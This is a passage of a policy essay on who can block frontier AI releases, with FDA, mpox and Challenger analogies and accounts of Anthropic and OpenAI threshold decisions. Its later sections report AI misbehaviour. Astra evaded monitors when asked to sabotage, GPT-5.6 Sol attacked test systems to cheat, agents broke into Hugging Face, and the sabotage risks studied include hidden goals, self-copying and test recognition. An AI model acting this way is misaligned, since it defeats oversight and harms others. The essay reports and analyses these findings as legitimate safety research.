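|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | The NSA director, for cyber ability only | Nobody named | Nobody |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, for foreign nationals' access |
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk | The developer, though the Commission can evaluate it after release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the market |
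| UK AI Security Institute | It reports test results only | It reports test results only | Nobody |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | The developer | The developer |

These laws are useful because they give the public a written promise to hold the developer to, but they do little about a developer that sets its thresholds too high and then follows them. They may also be short-lived. Ropes & Gray notes that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and that in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard.

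### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can give a federal official clear authority to refuse a release. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying their most advanced models. Companies that deployed one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, a company could meet the requirement to take part even if its model performed alarmingly in the tests.

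Several bills from 2026 are meant to make the current arrangements more accountable. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as combining transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes this bill as a sign that the department lacked this power when it restricted access to Fable 5.

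The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put civilians in charge of overseeing frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that this work "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", Nolan reports. The NSA would still be needed, because it has expertise and intelligence that a civilian agency lacks. It could advise a civilian official, who would make the decision, publish as much of the reasoning as possible, and answer questions from Congress.

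Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder for the government to refuse a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

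Court approval would have prevented much of what went wrong in June. Lutnick would have had to present evidence, Anthropic could have answered it, and a judge with no stake in the release would have decided. On the published evidence, the government would almost certainly have lost. The draft is also consistent with Anthropic's June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

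The difficulty is how much proof a court would require. Suppose it would block a model only if the model was more likely than not to be dangerous. In the invented case, where 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, a flag from one reviewer means a 28% chance of danger, so the government would lose. A majority vote against the model would mean a chance of about 62%, which would meet that standard, but the government would still have to prove that the harm was imminent. A 28% chance of a catastrophe is far too high to ignore, yet most models with that much risk would go on sale under such a rule.

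The developer would also control most of the evidence the government needs to make its case. Requiring the government to prove danger is fair only if officials can test the model fully, with its safeguards removed, well before the planned release. It would be better to let a named official suspend a release for two or three weeks on reasonable suspicion, with written reasons, and require a court's approval for anything longer. The official could then act as quickly as Lutnick did, but would have to justify the suspension to someone outside the administration to extend it.

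## Does a decision-maker improve on the panel's advice?

OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendation, and the NSA director must consult other officials but does not need their agreement. These powers improve decisions only if decision-makers overrule their advisers mainly when the advisers are wrong. AI developers have disclosed too few cases to show whether this happens. Drug regulation has a much longer record, and public health, spaceflight and laboratory experiments also provide some evidence.

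### When a sixth opinion helps

In the invented case, a majority vote of the five reviewers catches 84% of dangerous models and blocks 6% of safe ones. Suppose the chief executive is as accurate as one reviewer and judges independently of the panel. A chief executive who always acted on their own judgement would catch only 70% of dangerous models and block 20% of safe ones, so the company would do better to let the panel decide.

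The chief executive does better by treating his or her own opinion as a sixth piece of evidence. Assume that dangerous and safe models are equally common and that the two errors are equally bad. Each flag multiplies the odds of danger by 3.5 and each clearance by 0.375. If the panel passes a model by three votes to two and the chief executive sees danger, the three flags and three clearances give odds of danger of 3.5<sup>3</sup> × 0.375<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.3 to 1, so the chief executive should overrule the panel. If the panel had passed the model by four to one and the chief executive still saw danger, the odds would be only 0.24 to 1, and the pass should stand. A three-to-two vote to block should also stand even if the chief executive thinks the model is safe, because the odds of danger are again 2.3 to 1.

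A chief executive who overruled the panel only after a three-to-two pass would raise the share of dangerous models caught to 93% and the share of safe models blocked to 10%. Overall, the company would misjudge about 8.5% of models instead of 11%. This gain is useful, but it requires a lot of restraint and shrinks if the chief executive has read the same flawed report as the panel. Someone who knows things the panel does not, such as an official with secret intelligence, has good reason to overrule it more often.

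### How often the FDA departs from its panels

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Audrey Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares the non-binding votes FDA advisory committees held at 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did in the year after each vote. Of these meetings, 271 concerned new products, 78 new uses for existing products, and 27 safety measures such as stronger warnings.

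The FDA departed from its advisory committees' advice 22% of the time. Its decision was stricter than the committee had recommended in 62 cases and more lenient in 21 (Brennan, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 2019). Most of this three-to-one imbalance comes from the committees voting in favour far more often than against, rather than from greater caution at the agency. The FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

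The type of decision mattered more. Among new products, the FDA held back 48 that a committee had supported and approved only eight that a committee had opposed. On safety measures, it departed from the committee's advice in 13 of 27 cases, and in 12 of those 13 it did not take a step the committee wanted. The agency was thus stricter than its committees about approving new products but less willing to act against products already on the market. AI developers could easily behave in the same way, since restricting a model that customers already use is more disruptive than delaying a new one.

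The FDA also disagreed with its advisers more often when they were divided, which is when the invented case suggests that overruling them can help. Media coverage, public speakers and committee members' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on how often the FDA disagreed.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drugs and follows them for longer than the first study. It includes all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The agency's eventual action agreed with 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared. For new drugs, whether the agency appears stricter or more lenient than its committees depends on how long after the vote one checks.

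| New drugs, 2010–2021 | FDA had not approved the drug despite a favourable vote | FDA had approved the drug despite an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 (15%) | 8 of 66 (12%) |
| By November 2022 | 5 of 147 (3%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

After one year, the FDA seems about as likely to approve a drug its committee voted against as to turn down one its committee favoured. By the end of the study, it seems more lenient than its committees. Many of the later approvals did not really overrule the committee, because companies had time to produce new evidence. Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. For six drugs, a committee that had voted against approval met again and voted in favour.

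The FDA more clearly overruled its committee on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib. Both times, the committee voted to wait for the results of a trial, and the FDA approved the drug before the results arrived. When the same committee gave similar advice about a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, the FDA waited. However, it did not ask the committee to review the results, and Daval and colleagues found that the agency rarely did so in such cases.

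How often the FDA was stricter than its advisory committees also changed over time. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, nearly half of the stricter decisions came in 2008 and 2009, and fewer than a tenth came in the last two years of the period. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how the next head of the agency will behave.

### Agreement is not accuracy

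Neither study shows whether the FDA was right to depart from its advisers. Suppose a panel is right 80% of the time and the agency overrules it in 12% of cases. The agency will be right 92% of the time if every overruling corrects a mistake, 68% if every overruling replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and about 73% if it chooses which cases to overrule at random. In all three scenarios, the agency agrees with its panel 88% of the time.

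In general, if the panel is right in a share *a* of cases, the agency overrules it in a share *r*, and a share *s* of those overrulings are correct, the agency's accuracy is

a + r(2s − 1).

Overruling the panel helps only if *s* is above one half. If one kind of error is worse than the other, an agency may reasonably accept more of the milder kind, and the calculation has to weight each error by its severity.

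High agreement can also have causes other than good advice. Daval and colleagues suggest that the committees may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or meet under conditions that the agency has arranged to favour the answer it wants.

The committees' accuracy is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of which drugs deserved approval. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) estimated it by applying a statistical model to transcripts of FDA meetings from 2007 to 2020. They treated presenters' answers as imperfect signals of whether the product was safe and effective, and used members' questions and votes to infer how strongly each member wanted to avoid each kind of error, recommending a bad product or rejecting a good one. They estimated that seven of the 15 committees would make a correct recommendation more than 80% of the time, and that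 four would do so less than half the time.

Each of those four committees did very well on either good or bad products, for example by approving nearly all the good ones, and badly on the other kind. Canen and Iaryczower attribute almost all of the committees' low accuracy to members' preferences and very little to poor information. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a decision-maker could be most useful by correcting for a panel's preferences. Someone who knows that a panel is too lenient can examine its passes more closely without claiming to understand the science better than its members do.

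The FDA eventually approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back against a committee's advice. This doesn't settle whether the FDA improved on that advice either, because it may have been right to wait for better evidence, or it may have kept useful treatments from patients for years.

### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. The disease destroys their muscles and usually kills them between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta developed eteplirsen to make the body produce a shortened version of dystrophin. The drug's main study had 12 patients. In April 2016 an FDA committee voted 7–3 against ordinary approval, with three abstentions, and 7–6 against accelerated approval (RAPS, 2016). Accelerated approval allows a drug onto the market if it changes something measurable, in this case dystrophin, that is reasonably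 likely to predict a benefit to patients. Three of the six votes for accelerated approval came from the committee's consumer and patient representatives.

Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. A memorandum by the agency's acting chief scientist, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), documents the internal dispute over her decision unusually well. New data had shown that the drug raised dystrophin by about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, whose office had reviewed the drug, saw no good reason to expect such a small increase to help anyone. Woodcock answered that nobody had established a minimum useful level, and that refusing a drug that works is also a serious mistake when the disease is fatal. She also told the agency's review board that, without an approval, Sarepta would not have enough money to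 study similar drugs. The question the committee had voted on did not cover Sarepta's finances.

The review board found that Unger had an adequate chance to argue his case, but it was troubled by how early Woodcock had made her opinion known. She had leaned towards approval since 2014, and before seeing the reviewers' draft reports she told them that she intended to approve the drug. When she later circulated her reasoning, most of the reviewers saw no point in challenging it. One, who knew the relevant research well, told the board he had kept his comments to himself because the decision seemed already made. A decision-maker who gives an opinion early can therefore weaken the advice they receive. The head of an AI company could avoid this by saying nothing about a model until the advisers have written down their conclusions.

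Borio thought the data inadequate and worried that the approved dose was too low. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, saying he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. The FDA approved eteplirsen that September.

It is still unclear who was right. BioPharma Dive reports that the follow-up study the FDA required compares doses of eteplirsen and does not test whether the drug slows the disease. Two similar Sarepta drugs, which also won approval by raising dystrophin, did not produce a significant benefit on the main measure of a nine-year trial. Sarepta blames disruption from the pandemic, and by August 2026 the FDA had accepted its applications for full approval of both drugs and was considering them (Sarepta, 2026). These results make Woodcock's prediction look weaker, but they do not test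 eteplirsen. The case would be much more informative if Woodcock had required a trial that could have proved her wrong.

### Aducanumab

In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. One of the drug's two large trials appeared to show a benefit and the other did not. When asked whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain, according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab approval not recommended by FDA advisory committee*. Members also objected to how the FDA had framed the questions and to a briefing document that combined the agency's views with Biogen's, Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*.

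The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on different grounds. It gave accelerated approval because aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* points out that nobody had asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history", in words quoted by Walsh, Merrick and colleagues (2021), in *Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s disease?*

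The FDA never asked the committee about amyloid, so strictly speaking it did not contradict the committee on that point. Five members had voted that the drug affected the biology of the disease, while six were uncertain and none disagreed, but this result made it more important to go back to the committee. An AI company could create the same problem by asking its advisers whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and then releasing the model because of safeguards the advisers never examined.

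The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete a trial confirming the benefit. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in randomised trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024, citing a change of priorities and denying concerns about safety or effectiveness, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. It also ended the confirmatory trial. Two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Those results support part of the FDA's reasoning, but do not show that aducanumab worked or that the agency had enough evidence in 2021.

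### Fewer meetings and fewer votes

The FDA has meanwhile become less inclined to seek its panels' advice. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. In 2023 Califf, who was commissioner again, expected fewer votes at future meetings, according to *No more FDA adcomm votes?* (Brennan, 2023). In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he was considering abandoning meetings on individual drugs, which he thought were redundant and too much work for companies and the agency.

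BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA held only seven advisory committee meetings that year and went against the advice from three of them (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. The change may be real, but seven meetings are weak evidence of it. If the true rate had stayed at 16%, the FDA would have gone against the advice from three or more of seven meetings about 9% of the time.

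No FDA advisory committee discussed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, when one voted 6–3 against a breast cancer treatment and 7–1 in favour of a prostate cancer treatment. In *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, McKenzie quotes a consultant, Steven Grossman, who called the agency's recent emphasis on "fiat decision-making" unwelcome. Fewer votes also give outsiders fewer cases in which to compare the agency's judgement with anyone else's.

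Panels do not always vote cautiously, though. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite little substantive evidence that they were safe or useful (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). The recommendation suited the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. An official who overruled that panel might well have improved on its advice.

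### The mpox emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. In July 2022 the committee on the viral disease mpox could not agree, with nine members leaning against declaring an emergency and six leaning in favour. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, described himself as a tie-breaker and declared an emergency on 23 July. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

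More than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught the disease by then, and five had died. Supporters of a declaration expected it to spread further. Opponents pointed out that few patients became seriously ill, and they worried about stigma because most patients were men who had sex with men. New cases peaked the following month. By the time the emergency ended in May 2023, there had been about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths.

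It is hard to say whether Tedros made the right decision, because the fall in cases might have come from the declaration, vaccines, changes in behaviour or growing immunity, and the first two are connected. But he had good grounds for acting. The committee was closely divided, the outbreak was growing, and he could end the emergency later if it proved unnecessary. The WHO also published the split and the arguments on each side, so readers can see what he overruled. A finding that an AI model has reached a capability threshold is similarly reversible if it only triggers stronger protections, because the developer can relax them when better evidence arrives.

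### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that unusual cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest ring temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred, overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

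The engineers had presented their evidence badly. They concentrated on flights with ring damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather, so the link with cold looked weak. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster, chaired by William Rogers, also considered the flights without damage. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3%.

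The managers used their authority to overrule the engineers and reject a weak presentation, when they could have asked for the data on the missing flights. Plotting those flights would have taken much less than a night. A reviewer's concern about an AI model may also be right even if the reviewer cannot yet prove it. Before overruling a reviewer, a decision-maker should ask what further test would show who is right, and how long it would take.

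The Rogers Commission also found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objections. Thiokol's managers had changed the advice before it reached those officials. A formal right to overrule advisers is of little use if someone lower down has already removed the disagreement. This is a good reason to send written criticisms to whoever makes the final decision, as Anthropic promises to do.

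The *Challenger* and mpox cases show how overruling advice can go wrong or be reasonable, but not how often either happens. People remember the launch because it ended in disaster, and nobody kept a comparable record of the flights that went well after managers rejected an engineer's warning.

### Groups and leaders in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer. In *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had Princeton students do two tasks, both alone and in groups of five. In one, a computer drew coloured balls from an urn that was half red and half blue. At an unannounced moment the mix changed, and the students had to say which colour had become more common, losing points the longer they waited. In the other, the students set interest rates for a simulated economy and tried to keep inflation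 and unemployment near their targets after a hidden shock.

The groups did better than individuals in both tasks and did not need more data before acting. Whether they decided by majority or had to be unanimous made almost no difference. This is evidence against letting one person decide without a panel. It is also evidence against the common belief that groups must be slow, although Blinder and Morgan measured slowness by how much information the students used rather than how much time they took.

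*Leadership in Groups* (2008) repeated the interest-rate task with students at Berkeley, in groups of four and eight. Groups without a designated leader performed as well as groups with one, or slightly better, and groups of eight did only a little better than groups of four.

These results give companies reason to doubt that putting someone in charge of a panel is enough to improve it. They are less useful as a test of overruling, because the groups still made decisions together and the leaders lacked a chief executive's power to reject a recommendation. The students also shared the same information and had similar expertise. The experiments therefore didn't test the main arguments for a designated decision-maker, which are that this person may know something the panel does not, can weigh matters outside its field, or can act before it meets. A better experiment for AI would give a panel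 and a leader different evidence about a model whose abilities the researchers already knew, and let the leader overrule the panel in half the trials.

### The choice nobody sees

Outside the laboratory, incident records can show that a decision-maker was too lenient in overruling the panel, but not that they were too strict, because nobody sees what a withheld model would have done in wider use.

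Even when a decision-maker wrongly releases a model against the panel's advice, later incidents may not reveal the mistake. Suppose that a chief executive releases ten models against advice and that five of them are dangerous. If each dangerous model has an independent 20% chance of causing a detectable incident within a year, there is a 33% chance that none of them does. The chief executive would then seem to have been right about all ten models, despite being wrong about five.

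Drug regulators can learn something about the products they hold back, because companies often run another trial and apply again. AI developers could learn about withheld models more cheaply. They can test a model again as elicitation methods improve, give it to a few closely supervised users, or watch what happens when a competitor releases a model of similar ability. None of these shows exactly what would have happened if they had released the model, especially if the competitor has different safeguards, but any of them is better than assuming that a refusal was right because nothing went wrong.

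### Records that would settle the question for AI

A useful record would start before the decision-maker speaks, with each adviser writing down the probability that the model is dangerous. The panel would then record its discussion and vote. Yes-or-no votes alone don't show how unsure members were. Zhang told Brennan that her study missed the hesitation members expressed when voting. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines cancer experts who said they had struggled to choose.

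If the decision-maker departs from the advice, the record should state why and distinguish between new information, a different reading of the same evidence, and a different view of how much risk is acceptable, because only the first two can prove factually right or wrong. The record should also include a forecast that others can score later. At fixed dates, the developer would then add incidents, later test results and evidence from similar models, both for models it released and for those it withheld.

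Thirty days after approving a new drug, the FDA must publish its scientists' reviews and any assessments by its leaders (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*). Outsiders can then compare what the reviewers advised with what the leaders decided. AI developers could publish similar documents after removing details that would help an attacker.

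One company would need many years of records to show whether its decision-maker improves on the panel's advice. If 70% of the decision-maker's overrulings were correct, testing whether they were better than a coin toss would require about 47 overrulings with known outcomes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A developer that makes 20 relevant decisions a year, and overrules its advisers as often as the FDA departs from its drug committees' advice, would need almost 20 years. Ten such developers that pooled records kept in the same form could have an answer in about two years, if they could establish the outcomes that quickly.

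## What should happen when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers do not yet have pooled records of that kind, but they still have to decide what to do with models whose test results are inconclusive. The outcome depends on the default rule. A developer can require proof that a model is dangerous before restricting it, or proof that it is safe before letting it go forward. The same people looking at the same results can reach opposite outcomes under these two rules.

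### Proof of danger or proof of safety

In the invented case, a model's whole 95% interval falls on one side of the danger threshold only if the model scores 40 or less, or 60 or more. A developer that requires proof of danger would restrict a model only at 60 or more, and one that requires proof of safety would pass a model only at 40 or less. The model scored 45, so it would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

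| Share of all such tasks the model can solve | Chance of passing if the developer requires proof of danger | Chance of passing if the developer requires proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | over 99% | 54% |
| 45% | over 99% | 18% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 55% | 82% | under 1% |
| 60% | 46% | under 1% |

The developer defines the models at 50% and above as dangerous. Requiring proof of safety has the same effect as the ten-task safety margin, including its false alarms, while requiring proof of danger lets through most of the models at 55%.

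Sending the middling scores to the five reviewers only postpones the choice, because the reviewers can also fail to settle the question. Suppose one never replies and the other four split two against two. The model passes if the developer requires three flags to block it, but is blocked if the developer requires three clearances to pass it. These rules always give the same result when all five reviewers answer. When only four answer, the three-flag rule blocks 65% of dangerous models and 3% of safe ones, while the three-clearance rule blocks 92% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones.

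Nobody can exclude danger completely, so a developer that requires proof of safety also has to state how much doubt it will accept. If a false pass is *L* times as bad as a false alarm, holding a model back does less expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above

1/(1 + L).

If a false pass and a false alarm are equally bad, the cutoff for blocking a model is a 50% chance of danger. The cutoff falls to about 7% if a false pass is 14 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. When 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, a two-two split leaves a 16% chance of danger, so a split should block the model if a false pass is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

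The ratio also depends on what "holding back" involves. Writing an extra report about a safe model wastes some staff time, while withdrawing the model could cost the company and its customers a great deal. The same doubt may therefore justify a light precaution but not a heavy one.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company treat a new model as below a capability threshold only if it had mapped the likely ways of misusing the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker to draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant applying the fixed set of protections, called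 an AI Safety Level, that came with that threshold.

The default was different for small updates, which could be treated as safe without a full test. Anthropic had to test a model fully only if it was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or if six months of improvements in drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

Anthropic used the stricter default when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model did clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed Level 3 protections. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the protections without determining whether the model had reached that threshold. They included classifiers that screened requests and answers for weapons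 work, and more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, making a large model harder to steal unnoticed.

This precaution was sensible. The classifiers covered a narrow range of subjects, although Anthropic admitted they might sometimes block legitimate questions. The company also gained practice running the protections before it was sure it needed them, and it could remove them if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

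Taking precautions did not settle whether the models were dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic still gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed its thresholds. Once protections are in place, a developer has less reason to pay for the slow, expensive studies that might show whether the protections are needed.

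### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had the harder task of deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen easier tests so that a model with low scores would clearly be below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores at which these tests could no longer rule out that ability.

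Anthropic still found that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on the staff survey and on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. Some respondents thought the model might already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful supporting software. In one automated test, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with experimental software as with the standard version. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

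The company therefore did most of what a positive finding would have required. The policy called for Level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had made the risks from a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. Anthropic published such an argument on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". Its main claims are that Anthropic's training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, that tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them, and that its limited ability to reason secretly and plan long-term would make it hard for it to do serious damage despite monitoring. The report then applies these claims to eight ways the model might cause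 harm, such as secretly doing poor safety research or copying itself outside the company.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers two versions of the report, agrees with the overall conclusion but finds significant weaknesses in the reasoning. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals, partly because the model might have recognised the tests. It would also have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so the case for safety was weaker then.

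Anthropic was less cautious about a higher weapons threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. In a trial, Opus 4.6 helped experts slightly less than the previous model had, and their plans still contained critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold but admitted substantial uncertainty, partly because it had limited information about who might make such weapons and what help they would need. Crossing this threshold would have required much heavier protections, which Anthropic had not yet fully specified, whereas acting on the doubt about the research threshold mostly meant writing a report. This suggests that a default rule is hardest to keep to when it requires the most work.

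### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical finding for Astra, based on only a few days of tests and expert assessments. It began moving work on the model into isolated environments with restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

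The default rule accounts for only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Taking the doubt about Astra seriously allowed OpenAI to keep testing the model under tighter security. By the time it made the Critical finding on 1 September, it had prepared safeguards that it judged sufficient, and it released the model two days later.

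OpenAI handled the remaining doubts about those safeguards differently. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI promised to investigate but did not delay the release. It had reasons not to, since the evasion occurred largely in tests where OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. In another set of tests, which gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

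A clean result like that is encouraging, but its value depends on the number of tests. If Astra made no attempt in 100 independent tests, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI's standard for safeguards allows such doubt because it only requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A developer can therefore be strict about doubt when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but lenient when deciding whether its safeguards are adequate, where a mistake leads more directly to harm.

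### From fixed levels to written arguments

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report. Under the old policy, a model needed a particular level of protection if it had reached a threshold or might have. If Anthropic could not provide that protection, it had to restrict the model and might also have had to stop training more powerful ones. The new policy relies more on the arguments for going ahead that Anthropic makes in its Risk Reports.

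The new policy also turns many of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. These include a "strong argument" that a model which has reached certain thresholds will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic keeps some commitments regardless of what its competitors do, such as at least Level 3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

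Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that, besides Anthropic's worry about losing ground to less careful competitors, another reason for the change was that the old rules discouraged honest findings. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model is just below it. Anthropic also made the change because it had trouble with ambiguous thresholds, and a fixed level works badly if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

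A written argument can deal with ambiguity better than a yes-or-no verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can challenge a particular claim and ask whether the conclusion still holds if that claim is false.

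The answer depends on whether the conclusion requires every claim to be true or whether some claims can back up others. If it required all eight claims, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 66% chance of holding. It is much less fragile when claims back one another up. For example, if a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of failing to stop it, the chance of both happening is only 0.5%.

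*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the objections of the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic, in changing its policy, abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He is largely right, because the old policy attached a consequence to a failed argument for safety, whereas the new one mostly leaves the consequence to the company's judgement. A later revision clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

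Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In effect, Anthropic now starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do so too or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about such limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

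The new policy also removed the threshold about entry-level researchers, which Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Opus 4.6, and the commitment to write a safety argument when a model reached it. Anthropic may still cover much of the same ground in its Risk Reports. It could restore some of the old policy's discipline by stating in advance what happens if a reviewer rejects an argument. The wording of that rule would matter. Opus 4.6 would have passed if METR had to accept only the overall conclusion, but failed if METR had to accept every main claim, because it was uncertain about one of them.

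Anthropic may soon face this problem again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's current threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of progress, so if METR measured the same thing, the company is very close to the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company has not found any current model above the threshold but is still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed such acceleration immediately.

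Anthropic has taken some precautions without a positive finding of danger. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic can therefore still take precautions when danger is uncertain, but it decides how much to do in each case.

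### The case for precaution

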